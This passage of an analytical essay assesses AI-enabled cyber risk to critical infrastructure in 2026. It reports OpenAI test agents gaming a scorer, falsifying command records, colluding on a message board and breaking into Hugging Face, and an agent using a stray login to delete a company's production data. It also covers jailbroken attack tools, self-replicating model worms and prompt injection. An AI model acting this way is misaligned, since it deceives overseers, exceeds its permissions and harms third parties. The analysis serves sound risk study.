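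The case closest to an attack on the utility's pumps also comes from January 2026. Yeni Şafak reports that attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and that the model identified the interfaces staff use to monitor the equipment, but that the attackers failed to breach the operational controls. Recognising which systems belong to the plant is a small part of the knowledge that an office intruder usually lacks. If a strong password or a separated network stopped the attackers, such ordinary defences might work again, but if the model wasn't capable of continuing the attack, later models might get further.

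Robert Lee told the Financial Times, according to Adevărul, that the Russian groups blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 have collected years of knowledge about such equipment, and that feeding it into a model would let them attack on a larger scale. No recorded attack has yet confirmed this forecast.

ARTEX is a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for people who wanted to test their own security, and attackers were using it by August. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how it works. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX splits the objective into tasks and assigns them to several agents, which examine the target with existing security tools, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. People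 still supply the motive and choose the target, but they no longer have to know how to break into it.

The FBI issued a notice on 13 November about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the notice says that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The notice also says that some intruders went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that these were the fastest cases, not the average.

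The known campaigns differ a great deal in who was behind them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four:

- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, in which they stole about 8.2 million records.
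- A group that Microsoft considers aligned with China broke into the backup service of ConnectWise, a software supplier, and from there tried to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customers.
- A Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, tried more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

Accounts of the ConnectWise case conflict. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the break-in "enabled access" to the 2,250 customers, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised customers, about 7 per cent of the total. Vapor Panda got into at least nine of its targets, or roughly 4 per cent. Both counts could rise as victims investigate further, but the campaigns still seem to have depended on making many attempts, most of which failed. Such low success rates are workable for attackers who can try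 2,250 customers in one campaign, but not for a team that spends half a year preparing to enter one electricity company.

The argument that AI only exploits existing vulnerabilities looks strong in the South Korean bank case. IBTimes Australia reports that the victims lacked basic protections such as a second factor at login, so a patient human could probably have got in too. But the FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services that get less attention than a company's main website. Weaknesses in those systems may have gone unexploited mainly because looking for them wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

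All four campaigns targeted data and accounts. The FBI names energy and healthcare among the targeted sectors, but none of the incidents it describes involved pumps, breakers or other physical equipment.

### What the totals show

If AI were already making attacks much more common, the increase should appear in counts of all attacks, with or without AI. Charl van der Walt's team at Orange Cyberdefense has one of the longer series of counts. According to Adevărul, the team counted about 1,500 cyber extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026.

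The number of attacks grew by an average of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. If the rest of 2026 continues at the pace of the first nine months, the year will end with about 10,000 attacks, 41 per cent more than in 2025. The earlier growth rate would have produced about 7,270 attacks by the end of September. The actual number was about 230 higher, a difference of 3 per cent, which is small enough that one busy gang could account for it.

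Between 2020 and 2025, the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114, while attacks per group rose only from about 45 to 62. Most of the growth in attacks therefore came from the increase in groups. This pattern would fit with attacking having become easier for newcomers, but much of the growth must have causes other than AI, such as gangs renting out their software, because capable AI agents hardly existed for most of those years.

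Van der Walt used a strict standard in finding that AI ran none of these attacks by itself. The ARTEX campaigns might not meet it either, since a person chose the targets.

The NCSC's annual review covers the year to the end of August 2026. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the figures for that year, and Infosecurity Magazine gives those for the year before.

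| NCSC reporting year | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing its support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The fall in the NCSC's count from 204 to 80 is weak evidence that serious attacks became rarer as the models improved. In April 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that the agency was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) describes as fairly steady since the previous October. That rate would produce more than 200 incidents a year, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 80 unless the NCSC changed what it counts. The small rise in reports is a little more informative, although it also depends on how willing victims are to report.

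The review is clearer about how attackers get in. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with attackers exploiting an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. All four methods were common long before language models. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, adds that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

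That finding supports the moderate form of the existing-vulnerabilities argument, but it gives little support to premise 3, because an increase from two thousand phishing attacks to twenty thousand would not change the class of attack. Horne himself says the danger is growing because attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a once unimaginable scale.

Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75 per cent were probably linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. States already had skilled people, so if they still accounted for most such attacks, the less skilled attackers that AI could bring had either not reached infrastructure by then or were not yet numerous.

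### Why the totals haven't followed the tests

Undetected use of AI is probably common. Investigators see an intruder's traffic and files, which rarely prove who or what produced them. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used its model, and researchers at the security company Check Point learned about ARTEX partly from ten installations whose operators had left their databases open. A careful extortionist who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no such record.

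But undetected use of AI can't explain why the totals haven't risen faster, because Orange Cyberdefense counts an extortion attack whether or not anybody notices that AI was used. Secrecy matters more for states, which Marcus Hutchins suspects are saving their best tools for later. A state that had used AI to prepare an attack on a power grid would not show up in any of these numbers until it attacked.

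AI may also have already raised the totals above what they would otherwise have been. If better defences or arrests would have slowed the growth of extortion in 2026, AI could have contributed substantially to the count even if it only followed its earlier trend. The count alone cannot confirm this or rule it out.

The availability of easier methods explains more. Hutchins's point about phishing applies here, and the NCSC's four routes suggest that attackers can still get in with little effort. A model that writes good exploits is of little use to an extortionist whose victims give away their passwords. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender also writes in The Hacker News that AI-written ransomware is too unreliable for established gangs. If the program garbles the encryption keys even 5 per cent of the time, victims learn that paying doesn't bring back their files, and stop paying.

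Zugec also argues that language models are poorly suited to finding unlikely flaws because they predict likely text. The PHP and Mythos discoveries are strong evidence against this, and he concedes that newer models are starting to find complex vulnerabilities. His economic argument is stronger, but it also supports the view that AI adds risk. If an automated attack costs $5, even a victim who pays only $500 is worth attacking, and many small organisations have relied on being unprofitable targets. Bitdefender sells the kind of detection software that Zugec says is sufficient against AI attacks, so his reassurance deserves the same caution as Frenos's alarm.

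The availability of easier methods explains the small number of attacks on industrial equipment much less well, because attackers can't learn how a turbine works by phishing. Where a lack of specialist knowledge held attackers back, a model that supplied it would matter even if passwords were easy to get.

Delay probably explains some of the gap. Mythos Preview first finished AISI's range in April 2026, when only selected organisations could use it, and the NCSC's and Orange Cyberdefense's counts end in August and September. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change had kept criminals from adopting AI, but that these barriers were starting to fall. Open models were approaching the leading companies' models in cyber ability, and underground markets were selling versions without safeguards.

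Only about a month passed between ARTEX's publication and its first known abuse, which suggests that attackers adopt a tool quickly once it is free and useful. They may still have to wait for a better model to run in it. According to the FBI notice, attackers with ARTEX mostly use Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which rarely refuses a request when they describe the attack as a security test. If Frenos's results are a guide, open models were still far behind the best commercial ones at planning attacks on industrial systems. Most of these attackers are therefore not using the models with the most alarming test results.

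The news since September fits this explanation. The NCSC has reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks. In November David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described an extortion attack in which more than 30 agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm a company's defences, steal its data and lock its files. Enikos, citing the Washington Post, says people used the agents to commit a robbery. One case isn't enough to show a trend, and Kennedy works in the security business. If delay is the main explanation, the 2027 counts should show clearly faster growth than before, but if cheap alternatives are the main explanation, growth may stay at the old rate even as the models improve.

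The tests may also exaggerate what models can do against a real opponent. The best documented difference is that an agent on AISI's range can set off every alarm without consequences, whereas a real attack can alert defenders. The FBI says that ARTEX produces traffic that may do so, and Google's threat researchers found in November that such tools are still fairly easy to detect, although they expect this to change. Low success rates like Vapor Panda's would be expected if many of the targets had defences that the practice networks lack.

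Zugec grants that a noisy attack is at a disadvantage only if somebody is monitoring the network, and that investigators often find clear signs of an intrusion that nobody had acted on. AISI's undefended range is a good deal closer to a small town's water utility, with two operators and nobody watching the network after five o'clock, than to a bank with security analysts working overnight.

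## AI agents that attack without being told to

A person chose the targets in every ARTEX campaign, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. These cases count against premise 3, that AI adds little risk when humans can already cause the same harm by the same route. Humans could have broken into these organisations too, but there is no sign that anyone was about to do so.

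### What counts as an unprompted attack

An attack is unprompted if no human wanted that target attacked, regardless of how much of the work the agent did. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a criminal who used one of Google's agents to control eight computers in a dental clinic and get into its database. The agent did all the coding, produced 89 per cent of the text in the logs, and moved the operation to a new server in six minutes without the criminal doing any debugging. The attack was still misuse because the criminal wanted the clinic's data.

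Ordinary malfunctions don't count as unprompted attacks either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, when it began mass-deleting her email, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. This was a malfunction because she had given the assistant access to the inbox. It would have been an unprompted attack if the assistant had broken into a stranger's inbox to finish a job for her.

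Some cases are only borderline attacks. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki, which they used to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had tried to give them what amounted to read-only internet access, but the wiki accepted edits through the kind of web request they could still send. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls but hardly had to defeat any of the wiki's, so this was closer to unauthorized use than to a break-in.

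### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known unprompted attack took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

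OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing. To pass, an agent had to break into practice software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability couldn't be exploited, a mistake the test's developers hadn't noticed. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. One agent set up a message board in the store on the evening of 8 July. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

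Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. They didn't submit these flags, because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They then put much of their effort into fooling the scorer. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

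The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. As far as they know, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get past.

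OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent of them used the message board. But of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent refused.

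OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the internal model that was mainly responsible, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits, and they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The number of messages is therefore better established than the agents' reasons for acting, which their written reasoning may not fully reveal.

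### The other incidents of 2026

Companies other than OpenAI have had this problem too. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the industry's other incidents, including Anthropic's, similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. Another incident involved a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The portal is closer to critical infrastructure than a website for AI datasets is, but still much less critical than the equipment in a hospital ward.

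OpenAI's agents had done something similar in May, when they targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to Franzen, who cites Reuters. Researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there. An attack on such a library can spread far beyond it because programmers build its packages into their own products, and tampered software can cause expensive damage, as it did in the NotPetya attack.

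Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or roughly one for every six runs. This suggests that the laboratories' incidents weren't flukes, although an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in, and the rate in everyday use may differ from the rate in tests.

Sceptics can point out that most of the entries needed little skill, since the agents relied mostly on basic methods that any human intruder could also have used. They can also attribute the entries to the people who ran the tests and told the agents to hack. Several companies had misconfigured their tests, and OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to see how well they could hack at full strength. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the classifiers, programs that screen a model's activity for danger, were off.

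That describes the conditions well, but the incidents are still relevant to everyday use. The agents at OpenAI didn't rely only on carelessness. Franzen reports that they found a previously unknown vulnerability in the system meant to confine them. Safeguards aren't always on outside the laboratory either, because anyone can run a downloaded model without them.

The impossible tasks matter too, because they are common in ordinary work. When the consultancy wanted water prices for two hundred towns, its agent turned to the staff login only after finding that the utility's price page was down. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an agent told to collect data may break into websites for data it can't get otherwise. He attributes this to a lack of the common sense that lets humans understand unstated assumptions.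 That explanation doesn't quite fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on.

It is hard to say whether the known incidents overstate or understate the danger. Tests of hacking ability encourage hacking, so agents that summarise documents or book flights should access other people's systems without permission much less often. But AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and have staff who study them, whereas a small business might never find out that its agent had used a stranger's password.

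### Attackers that don't need a reason

Thin profits, fear of retaliation and the risk of arrest hold many human attackers back. None of these protected Hugging Face, because the agents weren't after money, weren't acting for a government and couldn't be arrested. They also came from a company that had no quarrel with Hugging Face, so a list of likely attackers wouldn't have helped.

The earlier formula for the yearly loss from an attack starts with the number of groups able to carry it out and the share that are willing. Unprompted attacks depend instead on how many tasks people give agents and how often an agent breaks into something while doing one. As an invented example, if people gave agents 100 million long tasks a year and one in a million led to a break-in, there would be 100 intrusions a year that no human wanted. At the same rate, 10 billion such tasks a year would lead to 10,000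 intrusions. All of these would be added risk, except where the agent had replaced a human who would have done the same thing.

Unprompted attacks also threaten different victims. The hospital controller that nobody had visited in fifteen years was safe partly because attackers could not make money from it. An agent might visit it anyway, perhaps because it stores a file the agent needs or has spare computing power. The agent may also be wrong about what it will find, as the agents were about the scorer. Defenders who try to predict attacks by asking who would gain from them will miss such cases.

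But the lack of a motive to harm also limits the damage. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, and Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A ransomware gang with the same access would have locked the servers and demanded money, and a hostile state might have destroyed them. Very few tasks require physical damage, such as making a water tank overflow, so deliberate physical sabotage is the least likely result of an unprompted attack.

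Accidents are more plausible. Vardi says his big worry is "some industrial disaster that's caused by an out-of-control AI", rather than a takeover of the internet. A single agent that mistook a pump controller for a file server could cause the kind of accidental disruption that Assante and Lee describe. There is no such harm in the accounts of the 2026 incidents, so this is a reasonable concern with no documented case so far.

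Agents face some restraints, since developers train them to refuse harmful actions and the companies that run them have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. In July, the training didn't prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could act on those worries only once it knew what was happening. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

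### Whether a careless human tester is a fair comparison

Companies regularly pay people to break into their systems, and a tester who mistypes an address can attack a stranger's system by accident. The incidents of 2026 can likewise be seen as failures to supervise a risky job. Matt Hartman, the former CISA official who wants companies to restrict their agents, tells Johnson that the trade-offs are "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

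The comparison with a careless human tester works fairly well for Anthropic's breaches, because the company had set up the tests wrongly and a human with the wrong instructions might also have attacked the wrong organisation. It works less well for Hugging Face, because those agents realised that the target was off limits. They also learned to falsify the records of their own commands. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain falsified records, although the ones the investigators saw were small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than the staff. A closer human equivalent would be a student who can't solve an exam question, breaks into the examiner's office to find out how the marking works, and gets most of the class to join in.

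AI agents can also join an attack in much larger numbers than human testers. Human testers have different characters and different worries about their careers, so one person's bad judgement is weak evidence about the next person's. Copies of the same model are much more alike, so if one copy will join an attack in a certain situation, most of the others probably will too. This is roughly what happened on the message board, where the group grew from one agent to about 700 attackers in under three days. A security firm could not hire that many people so quickly, or lose control of them all at once.

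The similarity between copies of a model also helps developers, because correcting a fault in the model corrects it in every copy, whereas dismissing a reckless human tester does nothing to improve the next one. Developers can also read what the agents wrote while they worked, which gives them more information than employers have about their staff. These advantages depend on whether developers can find and fix the fault. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

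The comparison to an absent-minded professional is a fair description of what went wrong in the test environments, and it suggests sensible precautions. It is a less accurate measure of the risk because it likens a large number of similar agents to a single person.

### The forecast of an internet takeover

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that the Hugging Face attack had been fairly harmless only because the agents weren't more capable. A large group of cooperating agents might behave just as badly but be much better at hacking. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

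The first half of his argument is sound. A group of agents with bad aims can do more harm if it is more capable, and the 2026 tests show capability rising quickly. The second half is incomplete because he doesn't explain how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, called the forecast "not a credible warning" for this reason. He points out in Johnson's article that Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement. These omissions matter because finding vulnerable devices is the easiest part, as the exposed refrigeration controllers showed. It is much harder to keep control of them while thousands of network operators, software makers and police forces try to remove the intruder.

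"The entire internet" is also a strange target. Vishal Misra of Columbia University tells CBS News that the internet consists of many networks, with millions of routers that come from different makers and run different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify makes a similar point to Sabin, and says it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

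Other critics focus on computing power. Matt Tait objects that the most capable models can't run on ordinary computers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos) argues more broadly that a swarm's need for models and computers to run them is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." Ordinary botnets cost their owners little to run because the malware on each device is small. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can see the activity and cut it off, while a freely available model still requires someone to pay for the computing.

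The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Lee's argument. All the agents depended on OpenAI to keep running, so OpenAI could have shut them down. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same time, including every coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues could identify, and the attack soon faded. But the investigators don't know why the agents stopped. OpenAI hadn't yet traced the attack to them, so it didn't stop them in order to end the attack. A provider with better monitoring might have ended it on the first day.

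Tait's objection is narrower, since this swarm attacked Hugging Face without leaving its developer's machines. But it would be much harder for a swarm that stays on those machines to survive detection, which a persistent botnet has to do.

Several experts who doubt the takeover still expect serious damage. Vardi says an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel tells Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. The RubyGems case makes this more believable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of the larger claim, says agents could in theory cut off a region's internet by hacking a power station or shutting it down with a staff member's login.

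The weakest arguments for the forecast skip the details. Matt Chessen of the research institute RAND tells CBS News that AI will find a way to outsmart people even though nobody knows how. Greg Notch of the security company Expel objects to this kind of reasoning, saying that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. A cleverer opponent may do things its victims can't predict, but that would support a forecast of two months or twenty years equally well, so it can't justify a date.

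Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. A leading company may lose less from a general slowdown than its rivals would. But warning that products like yours might wreck the internet seems a poor way to attract shareholders, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which was behind, largely agreed with Amodei. People's motives don't settle much here, especially since most of the quotations from security companies, both reassuring and alarming, also come from people with something to sell.

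One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. One can take that seriously and still think a takeover of the whole internet by September 2027, when Amodei's twelve months end, is very unlikely. It would require a series of successes that nobody has described, against defenders who would notice early.

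### Small models that copy themselves

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments that supply some of the missing steps. Its researchers avoided Tait's objection by studying much smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Smaller models need less memory, but a cheap device such as a television box still can't do much with one of these by itself, so the researchers had an agent divide the work of running a model among several devices.

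To spread this way, an agent has to break into new devices, set up a working copy of the model on them, and repeat the process from there. The results reported in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) and by other outlets cover some of the conditions for a botnet better than others.

| What the botnet would need | What the experiments found |
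|---|---|
| A way into other people's devices | Agents got in, but on a simplified network with some security measures removed |
| Computing power | Agents combined the power of cheap devices to run models |
| The whole cycle without human help | GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps, but not reliably all of them |
| Speed | On weak hardware, parts of the cycle could take days |
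| Access to powerful computers | No spread through commercial data centres |

The third row matters most. The models that could complete the cycle aren't the ones that fit most easily on cheap devices. Anthropic expects small models to close this gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, would have guessed the summer of 2027 but thinks Anthropic may know more than he does.

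A slow worm can still grow if each infected device infects, on average, more than one other before its owner cleans or replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm starts on 1,000 devices and takes four days to pass from one to the next. If each device infects 1.2 others on average, the fifteenth round of infections, after two months, adds about 15,000 devices. At 0.8 others, that round adds only about 35. A fairly small improvement in defences can therefore decide whether the worm keeps growing or dies out. Two months also gives device makers and network operators time to respond, which they hardly had when WannaCry spread.

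Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets for more than twenty years, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But he tells Engadget that the break-in in Anthropic's network was trivial, and he doubts that the experiments showed convincingly that a model could adapt to unfamiliar devices, which would be the real advance. Bailey co-wrote the main study of Mirai, a botnet of home routers and cameras that cut many people off from Amazon, Twitter and other sites in 2016. Mirai worked on many kinds of device, but its makers had to prepare the malware for each new type of chip. If a model could do that work, botnets would become cheaper to build and maintain. Bailey says this is "going to change the economics between attackers and defenders," but he doesn't expect the botnets to do anything new.

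Ciaran Martin told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). He called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". His criticism is fair if the experiments are meant to support the forecast of September. The experiments answer part of his question about persistence, because a botnet without a central server can't be shut down at a single point. They don't show how such a botnet would get into well-defended systems, and a model that fits on a few televisions is far less capable than the ones behind the Hugging Face attack.

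Larger models remain hard to move. A model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's article on an earlier study, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Even less powerful models can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

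The experiments weaken Lee's argument about the leash. He assumed that anyone who runs a freely available model has to pay for the computing, but when a worm runs on hijacked devices, their owners pay. Small models may therefore soon be free of the leash, though Lee and Tait still seem to be right about the most capable ones.

Anthropic's experiments tested whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would do so unasked. The Hugging Face agents looked for information and help, and the published account doesn't describe any attempt to move their own models elsewhere. A criminal who wants a botnet that is hard to shut down has a much more obvious reason than an agent does to release a worm that copies its own model. The first such worm may therefore be a case of misuse, even if nobody can control it afterwards.

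## Giving AI access to critical systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find logins before they could get in, but an agent at a water plant may already have one from the operator. This is the best case for the view that the danger lies in the decision to connect AI to critical systems, since a manager who never gives a model access to the chemical pumps doesn't have to worry about what it might do with them.

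Connecting the system adds risk even if the manager is to blame for doing so. The amount of added risk depends mostly on the safeguards between the model's output and the equipment.

### Advice, limits and control

Suppose the invented utility treats river water before pumping it up to the tank by adding a coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt particles clump together so the filters can catch them. Too little lets cloudy water and germs through, while too much wastes money and can leave residues. In this example, the dose is normally between 20 and 40 milligrams per litre, and today it should be 30. The utility has bought an AI system, which for some reason arrives at a dose of 300.

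If the system only gives advice, the figure appears on a screen and an operator decides whether to use it. Almost any operator would reject 300. A wrong figure of 22 is more dangerous because it looks normal, especially to someone who has followed the system's advice for two years without catching a mistake. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may overlook whatever it overlooks, and may lose the skill to run the plant without it. Like an error, a hostile instruction can do harm here only if it produces a number that the operator accepts.

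The utility might instead let the system change the dose by itself, but only between 20 and 40. If engineers set these limits in the controller, where the system can't alter them, and not just in the system's written instructions, the controller rejects a dose of 300. The worst an error or an attacker could then cause is a dose at the wrong end of the range. That can still do harm, since 20 may be far too little after a storm has filled the river with mud.

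With direct control, the system can set any dose the equipment can deliver, so the pump starts adding 300. It continues until an independent alarm goes off, somebody notices or the chemical runs out. If the system also runs the operators' screens, the operators may not notice for some time. The only remaining protection is the physical limit of the equipment. A dosing pump too small to deliver more than 60 would limit the damage from either an error or an attack.

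A plant can go from using AI for advice to letting it control equipment without anyone making a large decision. After operators have accepted a thousand recommendations in a row, someone will ask why they still have to approve each one.

### Plants where AI already sets the dose

AI controls the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration at the Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea, according to the American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited it. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the chemical dosing as minimal. K-water, the public company that runs the plant, completed a pilot there in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, according to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The city of Daejeon announced that its AI-based automatic coagulant system would be in full operation from May 2025, according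 to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

K-water has good reasons to do this. Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* quotes a World Economic Forum award citation that credits the AI system with cutting chemical use by 19 per cent and power consumption by 10 per cent, and improving labour efficiency by 42 per cent. K-water probably supplied those figures. AI may also improve safety. According to slides by Shin (2025), an operator takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality, because the operator has to test the water and work out a new dose. If AI reacts to a muddy river sooner, the harm this prevents should be weighed against any harm the system adds.

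The South Korean systems appear to calculate doses from measurements such as temperature, acidity and cloudiness. A model that reads only numbers can't receive a hostile instruction in words, although false readings could still mislead it.

It is hard to say how common such control is elsewhere. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small predictive models, for instance to balance loads. In a survey by the security company BlastWave, 5.0 per cent of respondents fully used AI agents for a task in OT security, and another 16.2 per cent were trying them out. Those agents protect industrial systems rather than run them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often AI sets the doses.

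### Text, logins and speed

A language-model agent would expose the plant to attacks that a numerical model would not. A conventional dosing program accepts only a few fixed commands, so it can't take instructions from an email. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the email as the same kind of text and has to distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instructions in text the model reads.

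Ed Williams treats this as an old problem, but programmers can reliably prevent many older versions of it by keeping commands and data strictly separate. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to do that inside a language model. *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a University of Edinburgh opinion piece, quotes a January 2025 international expert report that found attacks and defences both advancing "without a clear winner". The piece adds that developers often build on somebody else's model and inherit any flaws in it, including planted ones. A utility that buys an assistant from its pump supplier would have trouble finding out about such flaws.

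An agent also needs logins to do its work, and whoever takes control of the agent can use them. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found an older form of this weakness when it had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the models discovered that the SCADA gateway already had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller they had identified. From there they could send commands to the controllers and change what the operators saw. An assistant that reads email and has a standing login to each controller would be a second such gateway.

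In Computer Weekly's *ESET*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET recommends giving agents limited permissions, as companies do with employees. That would reduce the damage an agent could do, but an agent may not question a suspicious instruction as an employee would. If a supplier's email told a utility's bookkeeper to change a chemical dose, she would wonder why the supplier was asking her.

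Requiring a person to approve every change also helps less as the agent gets faster. If an agent proposes 480 changes during an eight-hour shift, the operator has one minute for each and no time for anything else. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Two agents that damaged live systems

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a login. It looked for another login, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the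 company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on that volume.

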